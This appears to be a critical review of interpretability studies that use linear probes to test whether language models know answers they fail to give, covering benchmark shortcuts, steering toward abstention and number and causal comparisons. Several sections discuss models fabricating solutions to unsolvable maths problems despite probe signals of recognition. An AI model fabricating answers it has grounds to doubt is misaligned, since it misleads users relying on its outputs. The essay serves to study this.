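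They also tested whether the probes from one benchmark would work on another, as a general signal for "this option is correct" ought to. Most transfers had little effect, and some lowered agreement. Among those that helped, probes from the linguistic BBH tasks raised agreement on GSM8K by 4.8 points, and probes from TruthfulQA raised it on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points. One-layer KAPPA with each benchmark's own probes had raised agreement by 20.1 points on GSM8K and 15.8 on BBQ-Age.

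Park and colleagues conclude that transfer works between tasks that need similar skills, and some of their more detailed results fit this. When they applied probes from GSM8K or the algorithmic tasks to the linguistic ones, the gains were mostly on questions about dates or coloured objects, which require some logic, and the losses were mostly on questions like film recommendations. Transfer also worked between benchmarks with different option symbols, so the probes can't have learned only which symbol to favour. Still, transfer was weak overall, as one would expect if each probe had learned a good deal about its own benchmark.

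### Learning the benchmark instead of the model

Unlike the model, a ground-truth probe learns from a benchmark's correct answers. If those answers share a feature besides being correct, the probe can learn that feature and beat the model, even if the model has no hidden knowledge of the answers. TruthfulQA and BBQ, the benchmarks with the largest gains, both have such features.

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of questions that come in a short and a long version. In one, two people are organising a book club, one aged 78 and the other 22, and the question is who was forgetful. The short version gives no more information, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. The long version adds a sentence saying which of them couldn't remember names. "Undetermined", or an equivalent phrase, is always the correct answer to the short versions and only to those, so it is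 the answer to half the questions.

According to Park and colleagues, the model chose "undetermined" in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. (They attribute these figures to Qwen, but the accuracies they report with them match Llama's.) Their explanation is that models tend to give a definite answer even if they have represented the correct one. But the probes may have learned only that "undetermined" is correct half the time.

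A hypothetical probe could choose "undetermined" for every short version and copy Llama's answer on every long one. If Llama chose "undetermined" on at most 27% of the BBQ-Age questions, at most 27 of its 59.9 points of accuracy came from short versions, so at least 32.9 came from long ones. This probe would get those points plus 50 for the short versions, a total of at least 82.9%. The real probe scored 89.1%.

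A linear probe could do roughly this by adding a fixed bonus to whichever option means "undetermined". The bonus would decide the short versions, where the model has little basis for choosing either person, but would be too small to change the long ones. Such a probe does use real information in the hidden state about how strongly the model favours a person, and it corrects for the model's tendency to abstain too rarely. "A badly set threshold" would describe the result at least as well as "hidden knowledge".

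However, the shortcut can't have been easy to learn everywhere. On the religion part of BBQ, which has the same structure, Qwen's probe gained only 0.7 points and matched the model's answer on 98.5% of the questions, while Llama's probe gained 10.6 points.

BBQ also contains many nearly identical questions. Parrish and colleagues generated the age questions from 25 templates by filling in different people, and Park and colleagues' three splits contain 22,080 prompts on age, or nearly 900 per template. Unless Park and colleagues kept all the questions from each template in the same split, they trained the probe on near copies of the test questions.

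### Text cues in TruthfulQA

The wording of the options in TruthfulQA contains cues to the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to choose the correct answer without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a version of TruthfulQA with two options, and 39% of the time on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

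The 83% doesn't all come from superficial cues, because a language model can sometimes tell that an answer is true without seeing the question. To exclude this effect, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier with no knowledge of the world. Its inputs are six features of the answer's text: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, the average length of its tokens and how varied its vocabulary is. This classifier separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Negation mattered most. A companion page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so "no" is often the right reply.

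Park and colleagues used one correct option and three wrong ones, so these figures don't apply directly. If the scores are normally distributed and the three wrong options are independent, an AUROC of 0.715 implies that the correct answer outscores all three about 49% of the time. Llama and Qwen, which could read the questions, scored 57% and 59%. A probe that combined what the model gets right with cues in the wording could plausibly get a good part of the way to 76% or 80%.

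Having several wrong options may make the correct answer even easier to guess without the question. Chandak and colleagues report that earlier work on the original multiple-choice version found that picking the odd one out worked well, because the wrong answers are often variations on the same misconception.

The benchmark's creators replied to that criticism in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), which introduced the two-option version. They found that nearly all models did better with two options than with the original five or six. Picking the odd one out requires more than two options, so capable models that relied on it should have done better on the original version. The creators concluded that models don't exploit the weakness to a significant extent.

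That is reassuring about the models' scores, but it makes the comparison with a probe harder to interpret. A probe trained on hundreds of labelled questions can learn that correct answers tend to be negations, provided that the hidden state contains the information, whereas a prompted model is not told about this pattern. If the probe used such a cue and the model did not, the probe's higher accuracy would look exactly like evidence that the model represents correct answers that it does not give.

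Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA do pick up such cues. Namjoo and colleagues used a language model to write 131 pairs of answers, which they then checked by hand. In each pair, the false answer is longer and contains negation and hedging, while the true one is a bare statement. On the companion page, a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA gets only 26.7% of these pairs right, far worse than guessing. After training on a subset of TruthfulQA without the most revealing pairs, it gets 45.0%. Park and colleagues' probes could learn from the wording in the same way, though they are not the classifiers tested here.

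Park and colleagues tested six other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA. The models' accuracy ranged from 40.7% to 79.5%, while the probes' accuracy ranged only from 69.5% to 89.1%. The weakest model gained the most from probing. Park and colleagues suggest that small models may hold more knowledge than they can use, perhaps because some of them learned from larger models. Text cues would also produce this pattern, since every model reads the same options.

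The successful transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age could have a similar cause. In both benchmarks, the cautious option is correct more often than the models choose it. A probe that had learned to favour the cautious option on TruthfulQA would also pick more correct answers on BBQ-Age.

This doesn't prove that the probes relied on cues. MMLU also has cues, yet the probes gained almost nothing on its science questions. However, cues that yield 39% accuracy may add little for a model that is already right more than half the time. A direct test would be to train the same probe on prompts that list the options but omit the question, so that any remaining accuracy would come from the options alone.

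### When the model writes out its answer

Park and colleagues also asked Qwen 2.5 7B the questions without any options, and GPT-4o-mini judged its free-form answers. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the multiple-choice results.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Ground-truth probe | Free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 80.1% | 41.7% |
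| GSM8K | 47.8% | 50.3% | 91.6% |

BBQ-Age gives Park and colleagues' account its best support. Without the options, the model's own accuracy rises most of the way to the probe's, which suggests that the model could often tell when a question had no answer and that the multiple-choice format interfered with its answers.

On TruthfulQA the model does worse without the options, which suggests that much of what the probe detects depends on having the options in the prompt. The model may still know 80% of the answers, because recognising a true answer is easier than producing one, and the questions are designed to elicit misconceptions. Applying one-layer KAPPA while the model wrote freely raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%. If the test used 276 questions, as the size of the test set suggests, that is seven more correct answers, which could be chance.

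On GSM8K, multiple choice and the ground-truth probe both miss most of what the model can do. When the model writes out the several steps of arithmetic in a word problem, each result becomes part of the text, and the next step can build on it. In the multiple-choice format, the model has to choose an option right after reading the question, so it must do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. The probe reads the hidden state from that same pass, so it can't find an answer the model hasn't worked out yet.

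Qwen's multiple-choice errors on GSM8K are therefore mostly not cases where the model has the answer but fails to report it. The probe's advantage is 2.5 points, while writing out the reasoning adds 43.8. Park and colleagues suggest that closing the gap might let models reason with fewer tokens, but on these figures the probe captures very little of the benefit those tokens provide.

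## Mathematics problems that have no solution

Probes can track both the correct answer and the model's own answer as a model writes out its reasoning. Xiros and colleagues did this in July 2026 with mathematics problems, most of which had no solution. They adapted Park and colleagues' multiple-choice design, using two labels instead of four. The ground-truth probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the output probe predicts whether the model treats it as solvable. The case of interest is fabrication, where a model writes a solution to a problem that has none. If the ground-truth probe predicts "unsolvable" while the model is fabricating a solution, the model may have recognised the problem's flaw without acting on it.

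### How the problems became unsolvable

In *ReliableMath*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 313 solvable problems, from school exercises to competition questions, and used language models to make them unsolvable. GPT-4o picked out up to three conditions in each problem that the solution depends on. For each condition, DeepSeek-R1 wrote one version of the problem without it and another with a statement that contradicts it. Automatic checks left 1,375 altered problems, and human experts rejected 273 of them. The remaining 1,102 include 537 that lack a condition and 565 that contain a contradiction.

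Xiros and colleagues gave these problems to seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (R1-Llama below), the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B, and Gemma 4 31B. They compared four prompts. The standard prompt only asks for a solution. The "aware" prompt also allows the answer "unsolvable", and the "biased" prompt adds that the problem is very likely unsolvable. The "conditioned" prompt, used only with the unsolvable problems, also names the two possible reasons, a contradiction or missing information. On the unsolvable problems, the models abstained (concluded that the problem was unsolvable) more often with each stronger hint. They rarely abstained on the solvable ones. Some of the increase may have come simply from allowing the models to abstain, since the standard prompt gives them no option except to solve the problem.

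The dataset includes a label for whether each problem is solvable. Llama 3.3 70B classified the model's verdict by whether the model had tried to solve the problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 solutions by hand. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.94 between Llama and each researcher, and 0.96 between the two researchers.

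The judge was therefore reliable, but the label is slightly ambiguous. The paper describes it as the model's dominant behaviour throughout the solution, while the judge was told to label the model's final position. A model that calculates for two pages and then decides that the problem has no answer could get either label. The human check followed the judge's instructions, so it wouldn't reveal this ambiguity.

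Both probes are logistic regressions on the same middle layer. Each of the 20 tokens sampled from a solution has the label of the whole solution. The training data contains about 100,000 tokens, pooled across all prompts.

### A licence-plate problem

One of the published examples asks how many licence plates consist of two different letters followed by two different digits, if "the two letters must be the same". No plate fits, so one could argue that the problem does have an answer, zero. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the requirement that the letters differ and calculated 26 × 1 × 10 × 9 = 2,340. It then halved this to correct for double counting, although it had counted each plate only once, and answered 1,170.

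Positive scores mean "unsolvable" for both probes. The ground-truth probe gave +0.72 and the output probe gave −2.59. Xiros and colleagues present this as a case where the model's internal knowledge that the problem is unsolvable doesn't appear in its answer.

A score of +0.72 may not support that reading. If it is the log-odds from the logistic regression, it corresponds to a 67% probability that the problem is unsolvable. But 81% of the ground-truth probe's training examples were unsolvable, so a probe that had learned nothing about individual problems would give 81%, or log-odds of 1.45. Against that baseline, +0.72 is mild evidence that the problem is solvable. This objection does not apply if training weighted the two classes equally, but the paper does not report any weighting.

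In the other published example, the problem is to divide 10 by 0, and the model replies that the result is undefined. The ground-truth probe gave +2.55, well above the starting point, and the output probe gave +1.92.

### What the two probes recovered

The table shows each probe's AUROC, the cosine between the two directions, and the correlation between the two readings on unsolvable problems. The figures for the reasoning models (R1-Llama and the two Thinking models) come from the final response, not the reasoning before it.

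| Model | Ground-truth probe | Output probe | Cosine | Correlation when abstaining | Correlation when fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
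| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The 81% share of unsolvable examples doesn't inflate these AUROCs, because AUROC compares one unsolvable example with one solvable example at a time. However, the ground-truth probe could score well above 0.5 just by reading the model's verdict. Depending on the model, the verdict was "unsolvable" for 23% to 46% of the output probe's training examples. Models rarely gave that verdict on solvable problems, so they must have given it on roughly 28% to 57% of the unsolvable ones. If a model recognises a share p of the unsolvable problems and never rejects a solvable one, a probe that reads only the verdict has

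AUROC = (1 + p) / 2

This gives 0.64 to 0.78. The ground-truth probes for the two Llama models fall within that range, so they may contain little beyond the verdict. The other five probes are above it, though the one for Qwen3 4B Instruct is only barely so.

A probe could also take a shortcut by recognising the conditioned prompt, because solutions written under it always belong to unsolvable problems. If the four prompts contributed equally, a quarter of the unsolvable examples came from this prompt, and a probe that recognised it and guessed on everything else would reach an AUROC of 0.625.

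Comparing fabricated solutions with solutions to solvable problems, under the same prompt, would remove both shortcuts. The model's verdict would always be "solvable", so a probe could not use it to tell the two groups apart. Xiros and colleagues don't report this comparison. However, their scores are for single tokens, many of which are equals signs or common words. Combining the 20 readings from a solution would probably give a higher AUROC.

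### Are the directions distinct?

The directions in which the models encode solvability and the verdict would be better described as partly shared than as distinct. Xiros and colleagues conclude from the cosines that they are distinct. The lowest cosine, 0.255 for Llama 3.1 8B (an angle of 75°), is far from 1 but about sixteen times the typical cosine of two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The highest is 0.647, an angle of 50°.

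Even that depends on how noisy the probes are, since independent noise 1.7 times as long as a shared signal would lower the cosine to 0.255. Across the seven models, the cosine tends to rise with the ground-truth probe's AUROC (the rank correlation is 0.82), and Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Llama have the two lowest values of both. This pattern is a sign of such noise, since noise in the ground-truth probe would lower both its accuracy and the cosine.

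Overlap between the two labels has the opposite effect on the cosine. The models rarely call a solvable problem unsolvable, so the shares given above imply a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.45 between the labels. The paper reports no cosine between two probes for the same label, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The correlation between the two probes' readings is lower for fabrication than for abstention in all seven models, which Xiros and colleagues describe as reduced alignment between knowledge and verbalization. But a correlation doesn't show which side of the threshold each reading is on. The ground-truth probe could read "unsolvable" and the output probe "solvable" for every fabricated solution, and the readings could still correlate perfectly if they rose and fell together.

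The lower correlation could also come from a narrower range of readings. When a model abstains, it often starts by trying to solve the problem and ends by rejecting it, so both readings may rise over the course of the solution. A fabricated solution doesn't end in rejection, so its readings would vary less and therefore correlate less, even if solvability and verdict were related in the same way inside the model.

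### Unsolvable or merely edited

DeepSeek-R1 rewrote all the unsolvable problems and none of the solvable ones. The ground-truth label therefore also separates edited problems from originals, so a probe could learn to detect the editing. An added condition may fit its sentence awkwardly, as in the licence-plate problem, and DeepSeek-R1 may have a recognisable style. The originals also come from public collections that the models may have seen in training, so the probe could be detecting familiar text.

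Some of these cues are hard to separate from solvability itself. For example, anyone who notices that the letters must be both different and the same has found the reason no plate exists. But a hidden state can encode that a sentence is odd without encoding that the problem has no solution.

The problems that the experts rejected could be used to test whether a probe detects solvability or editing. The experts were told to reject altered problems that still had a solution, as well as those with more than one changed condition. Any rejected problem that is still solvable was edited in the same way as the unsolvable ones. A probe for solvability should group it with the originals, whereas a probe for editing should group it with the unsolvable problems.

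Work on reading comprehension shows how much a trained probe can depend on its dataset. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions about a passage that might not contain the answer. A logistic regression found about 87% of the unanswerable questions when trained and tested on the same dataset. On datasets it hadn't seen, that share fell by an average of 30.2%.

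They also found a direction another way. At each layer and at several token positions, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They then added each difference to the model's hidden states and kept the one that most increased abstention. This direction did slightly worse on its own dataset, at 82% to 84%, but fell by only 7.4% on the others. Xiros and colleagues tested their probes on new problems from the same benchmark, so their results don't show how well the probes would work on other datasets.

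### Which reading changes after a hint

Xiros and colleagues compared the probes' readings on each unsolvable problem under different prompts to see what a hint changes inside the model. A reading flips when it crosses the probe's threshold. The table shows the percentage of readings that flip between the standard and the biased prompt.

| Model | Output probe only | Ground-truth probe only | Both probes |
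|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 36.6 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 29.5 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 44.1 | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 27.1 | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 40.0 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.2 | 8.4 | 6.7 |

The output probe flips more often, and Xiros and colleagues infer that hints mainly change what the model says about solvability, not its internal understanding. But the ground-truth probe also flips in 15% to 30% of cases (the sum of the last two columns). Under the milder "aware" prompt, the two probes flip almost equally often in Llama 3.1 8B, at 25.3% for the ground-truth probe and 26.6% for the output probe.

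Much of the difference comes from the probes' training. The prompt often changes the model's verdict but not whether a problem is solvable, so training on pooled prompts teaches the output probe to respond to hints and mostly teaches the ground-truth probe to ignore them. Also, 81% of the ground-truth probe's training examples were unsolvable, so it probably already classifies most of these problems as unsolvable under the standard prompt, which leaves fewer readings that a hint could move across the threshold.

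The same objection applies to another of the paper's findings, that the output probe's readings differ more between fabricated and abstaining solutions than the ground-truth probe's do. On unsolvable problems, the output probe is trained to tell these two kinds of solution apart, while the ground-truth probe is trained with the same label for both.

Flip rates also need a baseline. A different prompt leads the model to write a different solution, so the probes read different tokens, and some readings near the threshold will flip by chance. Comparing pairs of solutions sampled under the same prompt would show how often that happens.

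### The two signals during reasoning

Reasoning models write a long working text before their final response. Xiros and colleagues divided both parts into segments for the three reasoning models and measured each probe's AUROC in each segment. The ground-truth probe was above chance from the first segment, stayed fairly level, and declined slightly in the final response. The output probe started below the ground-truth probe, improved steadily, overtook it partway through, and peaked in the final response. From this, they argue that the models register solvability early and form their verdict gradually.

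The output probe's rise is partly due to what the model has already written. Near the end of a solution, the text often states the verdict, and the hidden states carry information about that text. The probe's readings in the early segments are more informative because it has to predict a verdict that the model has not yet written. The ground-truth probe's early success is consistent with the claim that models recognise unsolvable problems quickly, but the probe could instead be detecting signs of editing in the problem, which are present before the model writes anything.

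Hints also affected the working text and the final response differently. Under the biased prompt, only the output probe flipped in 17% to 27% of cases in the working text, compared with 37% to 44% in the final response. A model can therefore change its stated verdict after a hint while its preceding reasoning changes less.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, report a different curve for five reasoning models, including R1-Llama. The accuracy of their ground-truth probes rose steadily during the reasoning and mostly exceeded 80% by the end, where guessing would give 50%. The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues averaged the probe's readings over all the tokens up to each point. An average of noisy readings becomes more accurate as readings are added, even if the individual readings do not improve.

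They also looked for signs in the models' writing that the models recognised the flaw in a problem. They interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the solutions that had run out of tokens without reaching a conclusion, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these points. This is good evidence, obtained without a probe, that the models could sometimes recognise the flaw. The models were also often right when asked to explain why the question was unanswerable, but that request reveals that the question has no answer.

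### Steering towards abstention

If the probes find directions that the model uses, pushing the hidden state along them should make it abstain more often. Xiros and colleagues changed the hidden state at each token the model wrote:

h′ = h + m α w

Here w is a direction of length one, α is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and m sets the strength, so m = 0.1 moves the hidden state by a tenth of that average length. They tried the ground-truth probe's direction, the output probe's direction and a combination of both on 280 unsolvable and 280 solvable samples.

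Unrestricted steering made Qwen3 4B Instruct reject problems whether or not they had a solution. The model normally abstained on about 1% of the solvable problems, but under strong steering along the output direction or the combined direction, it abstained on roughly 60% to 80% of them.

The researchers then added a gate that applied the push only at tokens where the ground-truth probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. With the gate, abstention stayed low on solvable problems and still rose on unsolvable ones in both Qwen Instruct models. The combined direction worked best in the 4B model, while the ground-truth direction alone worked best in the 30B model.

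The low rate of false abstentions may not carry over to new problems. The benchmark has only 313 solvable problems, and about five sixths of the data went into training the probes. If the 280 solvable samples are all distinct problems, more than 220 of them must also be in the training data. The ground-truth probe had already learned that those problems were solvable, which would help prevent false abstentions.

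The gate also limits what the gains show about the model, because a probe trained on the correct labels controls when to push, so the model doesn't have to use its own information about solvability. The ground-truth direction in the 30B model has a cosine of 0.647 with the output direction, so the result for it may be weaker evidence than it looks. A push along the ground-truth direction moves the output probe's reading about 65% as far as an equal push along the output direction would, and this overlap could be what makes the model abstain.

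*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a design that would help here. It splits two confidence directions in Gemma 4 31B into a shared component and a component of each that is orthogonal to the other direction. It then uses the orthogonal components to steer whether the model answers or abstains.

Liu and colleagues also use a probe to decide when to intervene, but then encourage the model to abstain. In R1-Llama, this raised abstention on one set of unanswerable problems from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%.

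### No effect in Gemma and Llama

The same steering had no statistically significant effect on the abstention rate in Gemma 4 31B or Llama 3.1 8B at any strength, with or without the gate. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the two directions are present in these models but "not causally load-bearing for abstention".

After steering, the measured hidden states had shifted along the chosen directions, but this has to happen at the steered layer, because adding a positive multiple of w to h always increases wᵀh. Inaccurate output probes don't explain why steering failed in Llama and Gemma, where their AUROC was 0.844 and 0.884, compared with 0.831 and 0.850 in the Qwen models that did respond. How well a probe reads the verdict therefore doesn't predict whether steering along its direction changes the verdict.

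Related models do contain directions that control abstention. When Lavi and colleagues added their direction to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B strongly enough, the models abstained in 96% of cases. Removing it made them more likely to answer even when the passage lacked the answer. They had chosen the direction for its effect on abstention, whereas Xiros and colleagues took theirs from the probes' weights. Lavi and colleagues also measured the effect on a single word, "unanswerable", at the start of a short reply, while a model solving a mathematics problem may write for pages before it states whether the problem has a solution. The null result therefore rules out only these directions as a means of control in Gemma and Llama, and others might work.

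Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, report another null result, although they label a problem "solvable" if the model itself solves it. From 3,000 problems, they selected 423 that the model had solved and 423 that it had not, matched for topic and length. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt predicted success with 70% to 75% accuracy in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, and non-linear probes did no better.

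Sanyal and colleagues then pushed the hidden state at that token along the probe's direction. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the probe's average estimate of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model's accuracy stayed at 8.4%. The pattern was the same for logic puzzles, coding and planning. They conclude that the model's assessment of a problem has no causal effect on how well the model solves it.

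That conclusion goes further than this experiment supports. A model that lacks the method for a hard problem wouldn't gain it from a higher estimate of its chances, so accuracy would be expected to stay the same even if the model used the estimate. Lowering the estimate is a better test, because a model that expected to fail might give up on problems it could solve. On mathematics problems that the model usually solved, steering lowered the probe's estimate from 0.94 to 0.05, and accuracy barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.2%. But Sanyal and colleagues steered only one token before the solution began and measured only whether the answers were correct. An estimate of success could still affect whether a model expresses doubt or abstains when the prompt allows it.

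## Correct readings beside answers near chance

In the mathematics experiments, the ground-truth probes were only moderately accurate. Two papers from 2026 report a much larger gap between probe and model. Their linear probes are right more than 93% of the time, while the models mostly do little better than chance. A gap that wide can't be noise. But for it to be evidence that the model found an answer and failed to give it, the probe and the model must be tested on the same question under the same conditions, and the model's answers must depend on the question.

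### Numbers in two notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked language models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but on mixed pairs even GPT-4.1 was right only 94.2% of the time, and seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did far worse.

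The paper's first probes use linear regression to predict the base-2 logarithm of a single number from the hidden state at the numeral's last token. For Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% on the synthetic questions and 19.06% on numerals in scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the lower error depends on the fixed wording of the questions. The higher error may partly reflect the type of probe. According to *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026), models represent numbers in sine-wave patterns, and a probe has to account for these patterns to measure how accurately a model encodes numbers.

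Even an error of 2.3% is too large for the example above, because 570 and 580 differ by only 1.8%. Across the models, comparing two size readings was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. Yuchi and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe, a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the first number is larger. They trained it on 8,000 pairs and tested it on 1,600.

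| Model | Model's accuracy | Comparison probe | Lowest possible probe accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 88.5% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.3% |

(R1-Qwen, like R1-Llama, learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.) The last column assumes that the probe and the model answered the same test pairs, and that all of the probe's mistakes fall on questions the model also got wrong. If A is the probe's accuracy and M the model's, then

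A_wrong ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / (1 − M)

The minimum is at least 86% for every model, so these probes can't be copying the model's answers, unlike the probe on the MMLU science questions, which mostly did.

### The example in the prompt

The probes read hidden states from a prompt that contains only the question. To collect answers, Yuchi and colleagues put a solved example before the question, because the models had no training for the task. The probes therefore did not read the hidden states that produced the answers. A model might compare the numbers when given only the question, but follow the pattern of the example when there is one. Training the probe on hidden states from the longer prompt would show whether the correct comparison is still present in them when the model gives the wrong answer.

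Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the values. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that these models were copying the position of the correct number in the example, although the example they print has the correct number first. When they swapped the example's two numbers, Llama 2 switched too, always choosing the position that was correct in the example. Mistral and R1-Llama had the same tendency, but more weakly. Llama 2's accuracy of 50.8% therefore only shows that the larger number was in the favoured position about half the time.

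More examples helped every model. With five examples, whose correct answers alternate between the two positions, the bias disappeared in Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, but not in R1-Llama. *1,729 vs. 1729* (2026) similarly reports that a few solved examples or an explicit key to the numerals greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on numbers in unusual scripts and formats. Some of the gap in the table is therefore a failure to pick up the task from one example, but not all of it, because even with five examples the small models stayed near chance on numbers within about 7% of each other.

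The layer at which the comparison becomes readable may explain some of the remaining errors. The numbers' sizes are readable after several layers, but the comparison is readable only later. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the most accurate representations form too late to affect the answer. This is plausible because, after the comparison, the model still needs an attention block to copy the larger number from the question.

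They also found that the accuracy of probes on the first three layers, though low, correlated strongly with the accuracy of the models' answers. For the best probes in the table, the rank correlation with answer accuracy is much weaker, at only 0.32. Seven models are too few to draw firm conclusions from either result, especially when two of the lowest scores come from choosing answers by position.

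### Why a near-constant answer has no direction

Yuchi and colleagues did not train an output probe, and they would have learned almost nothing from one for Llama 2 and Mistral. If a model always chooses the second number, a probe can predict its answer perfectly without reading the hidden state. A logistic regression trained with a penalty on large weights then has w = 0 and predicts from the constant b alone. Its cosine with a ground-truth probe is undefined, because the formula divides by the length of w, which is zero. The covariance-weighted cosine is also undefined, because the probe's readings don't vary.

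A few exceptions make the cosine computable but hardly more meaningful. If the model chose the first number on 80 of 8,000 training pairs, the output probe's direction would depend on whatever those 80 pairs happened to have in common. The probe would still be at least 99% accurate if it ignored them, so high accuracy wouldn't show that its direction is right.

The bias also limits how closely the answers can follow the truth. Suppose that each number is the larger one half the time, and that the model chooses the first number on a share p of the questions. Even if it is right every time it does so, the correlation between its answers and the correct ones is only

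√(p / (1 − p))

With p = 2%, the correlation is 0.14 and the model's accuracy is 52%. The low correlation reflects the model's bias, so it isn't evidence of separate directions for the truth and the answer.

A better target for the output probe would be the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, which can vary a lot even if it never changes sign. This difference might closely follow the correct comparison, plus a constant preference for the second number. In that case, changing the threshold would be enough to correct the model's answers.

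### Training the models to compare

To test whether better internal comparisons cause better answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the seven models on the 8,000 training pairs. They did this once with the usual loss for predicting the answer's tokens and once with the comparison probe's loss added:

L = L_LM + 0.02 L_cls

The probe was about 90% of the way through the layers, and training on its loss also changed the earlier layers. Average accuracy rose from 57.33% to 91.61% with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 94.83% with the probe's loss added.

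Before fine-tuning, the probes' average accuracy was 39 points above the models', but the probes had been trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models had been given only one example. Fine-tuning the models on the same pairs reduced the difference to less than five points, so most of the gap could be closed with the kind of training the probes had. This doesn't show whether fine-tuning connected an existing comparison to the output or taught the models to compare.

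The added loss gained another 3.22 points on average. About half of that gain came from R1-Qwen, which rose from 84.06% to 95.19%, while Llama 2 barely changed and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that "better knowledge causally leads to better generation". The experiment shows that training a model to make the comparison readable can improve its answers. However, the extra loss also trains the model more directly on which number is larger, and that might help whatever the hidden states contained beforehand. The experiment also doesn't show that the original models had a correct comparison and ignored it. Showing that would require changing the hidden state during a run, and Yuchi and colleagues list the lack of such a test among their limitations.

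Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used a probe to find a pattern in number embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its number tokens. Aligning the embeddings with this pattern reduced arithmetic errors. They also found that imprecise embeddings explain many of the errors in elementary arithmetic. Those errors would come from the representation itself, not from a failure to report it.

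### Causal questions that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a similar gap for questions about cause and effect. They used CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short stories. Some of the stories contradict common sense, for example by saying that smoking prevents lung cancer. Familiar wording seems to affect answers on this benchmark. *Caliper* (2026) found that accuracy drops when a story's words change but its causal structure doesn't, and that the drop disappears for stories made of nonsense words.

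Ding and Zhang trained a logistic regression probe only on stories that agree with common sense, then froze it and applied it to 80 questions whose stories contradict common sense. A probe that had merely learned which claims are plausible would get these questions wrong. They also paired each question with a counterfactual version that reverses cause and effect, so a correct reading has to change too. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was at least 96.9%, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time.

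Ding and Zhang interpret the wrong answers as a return to common sense, but models that consistently did that would be wrong on nearly all of these questions, not half of them. Qwen2.5 7B also seems to have been close to guessing on both kinds of question, since it was right on only 53.7% of the commonsense questions and 50.0% of the others. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B, answered "yes" every time and were right 47.5% of the time, because "yes" is the correct answer to 47.5% of the questions. Ding and Zhang cite that same percentage to argue that the accuracies aren't what a constant answer would produce, which is wrong for these two models. An output probe would be as uninformative for them as for Llama 2.

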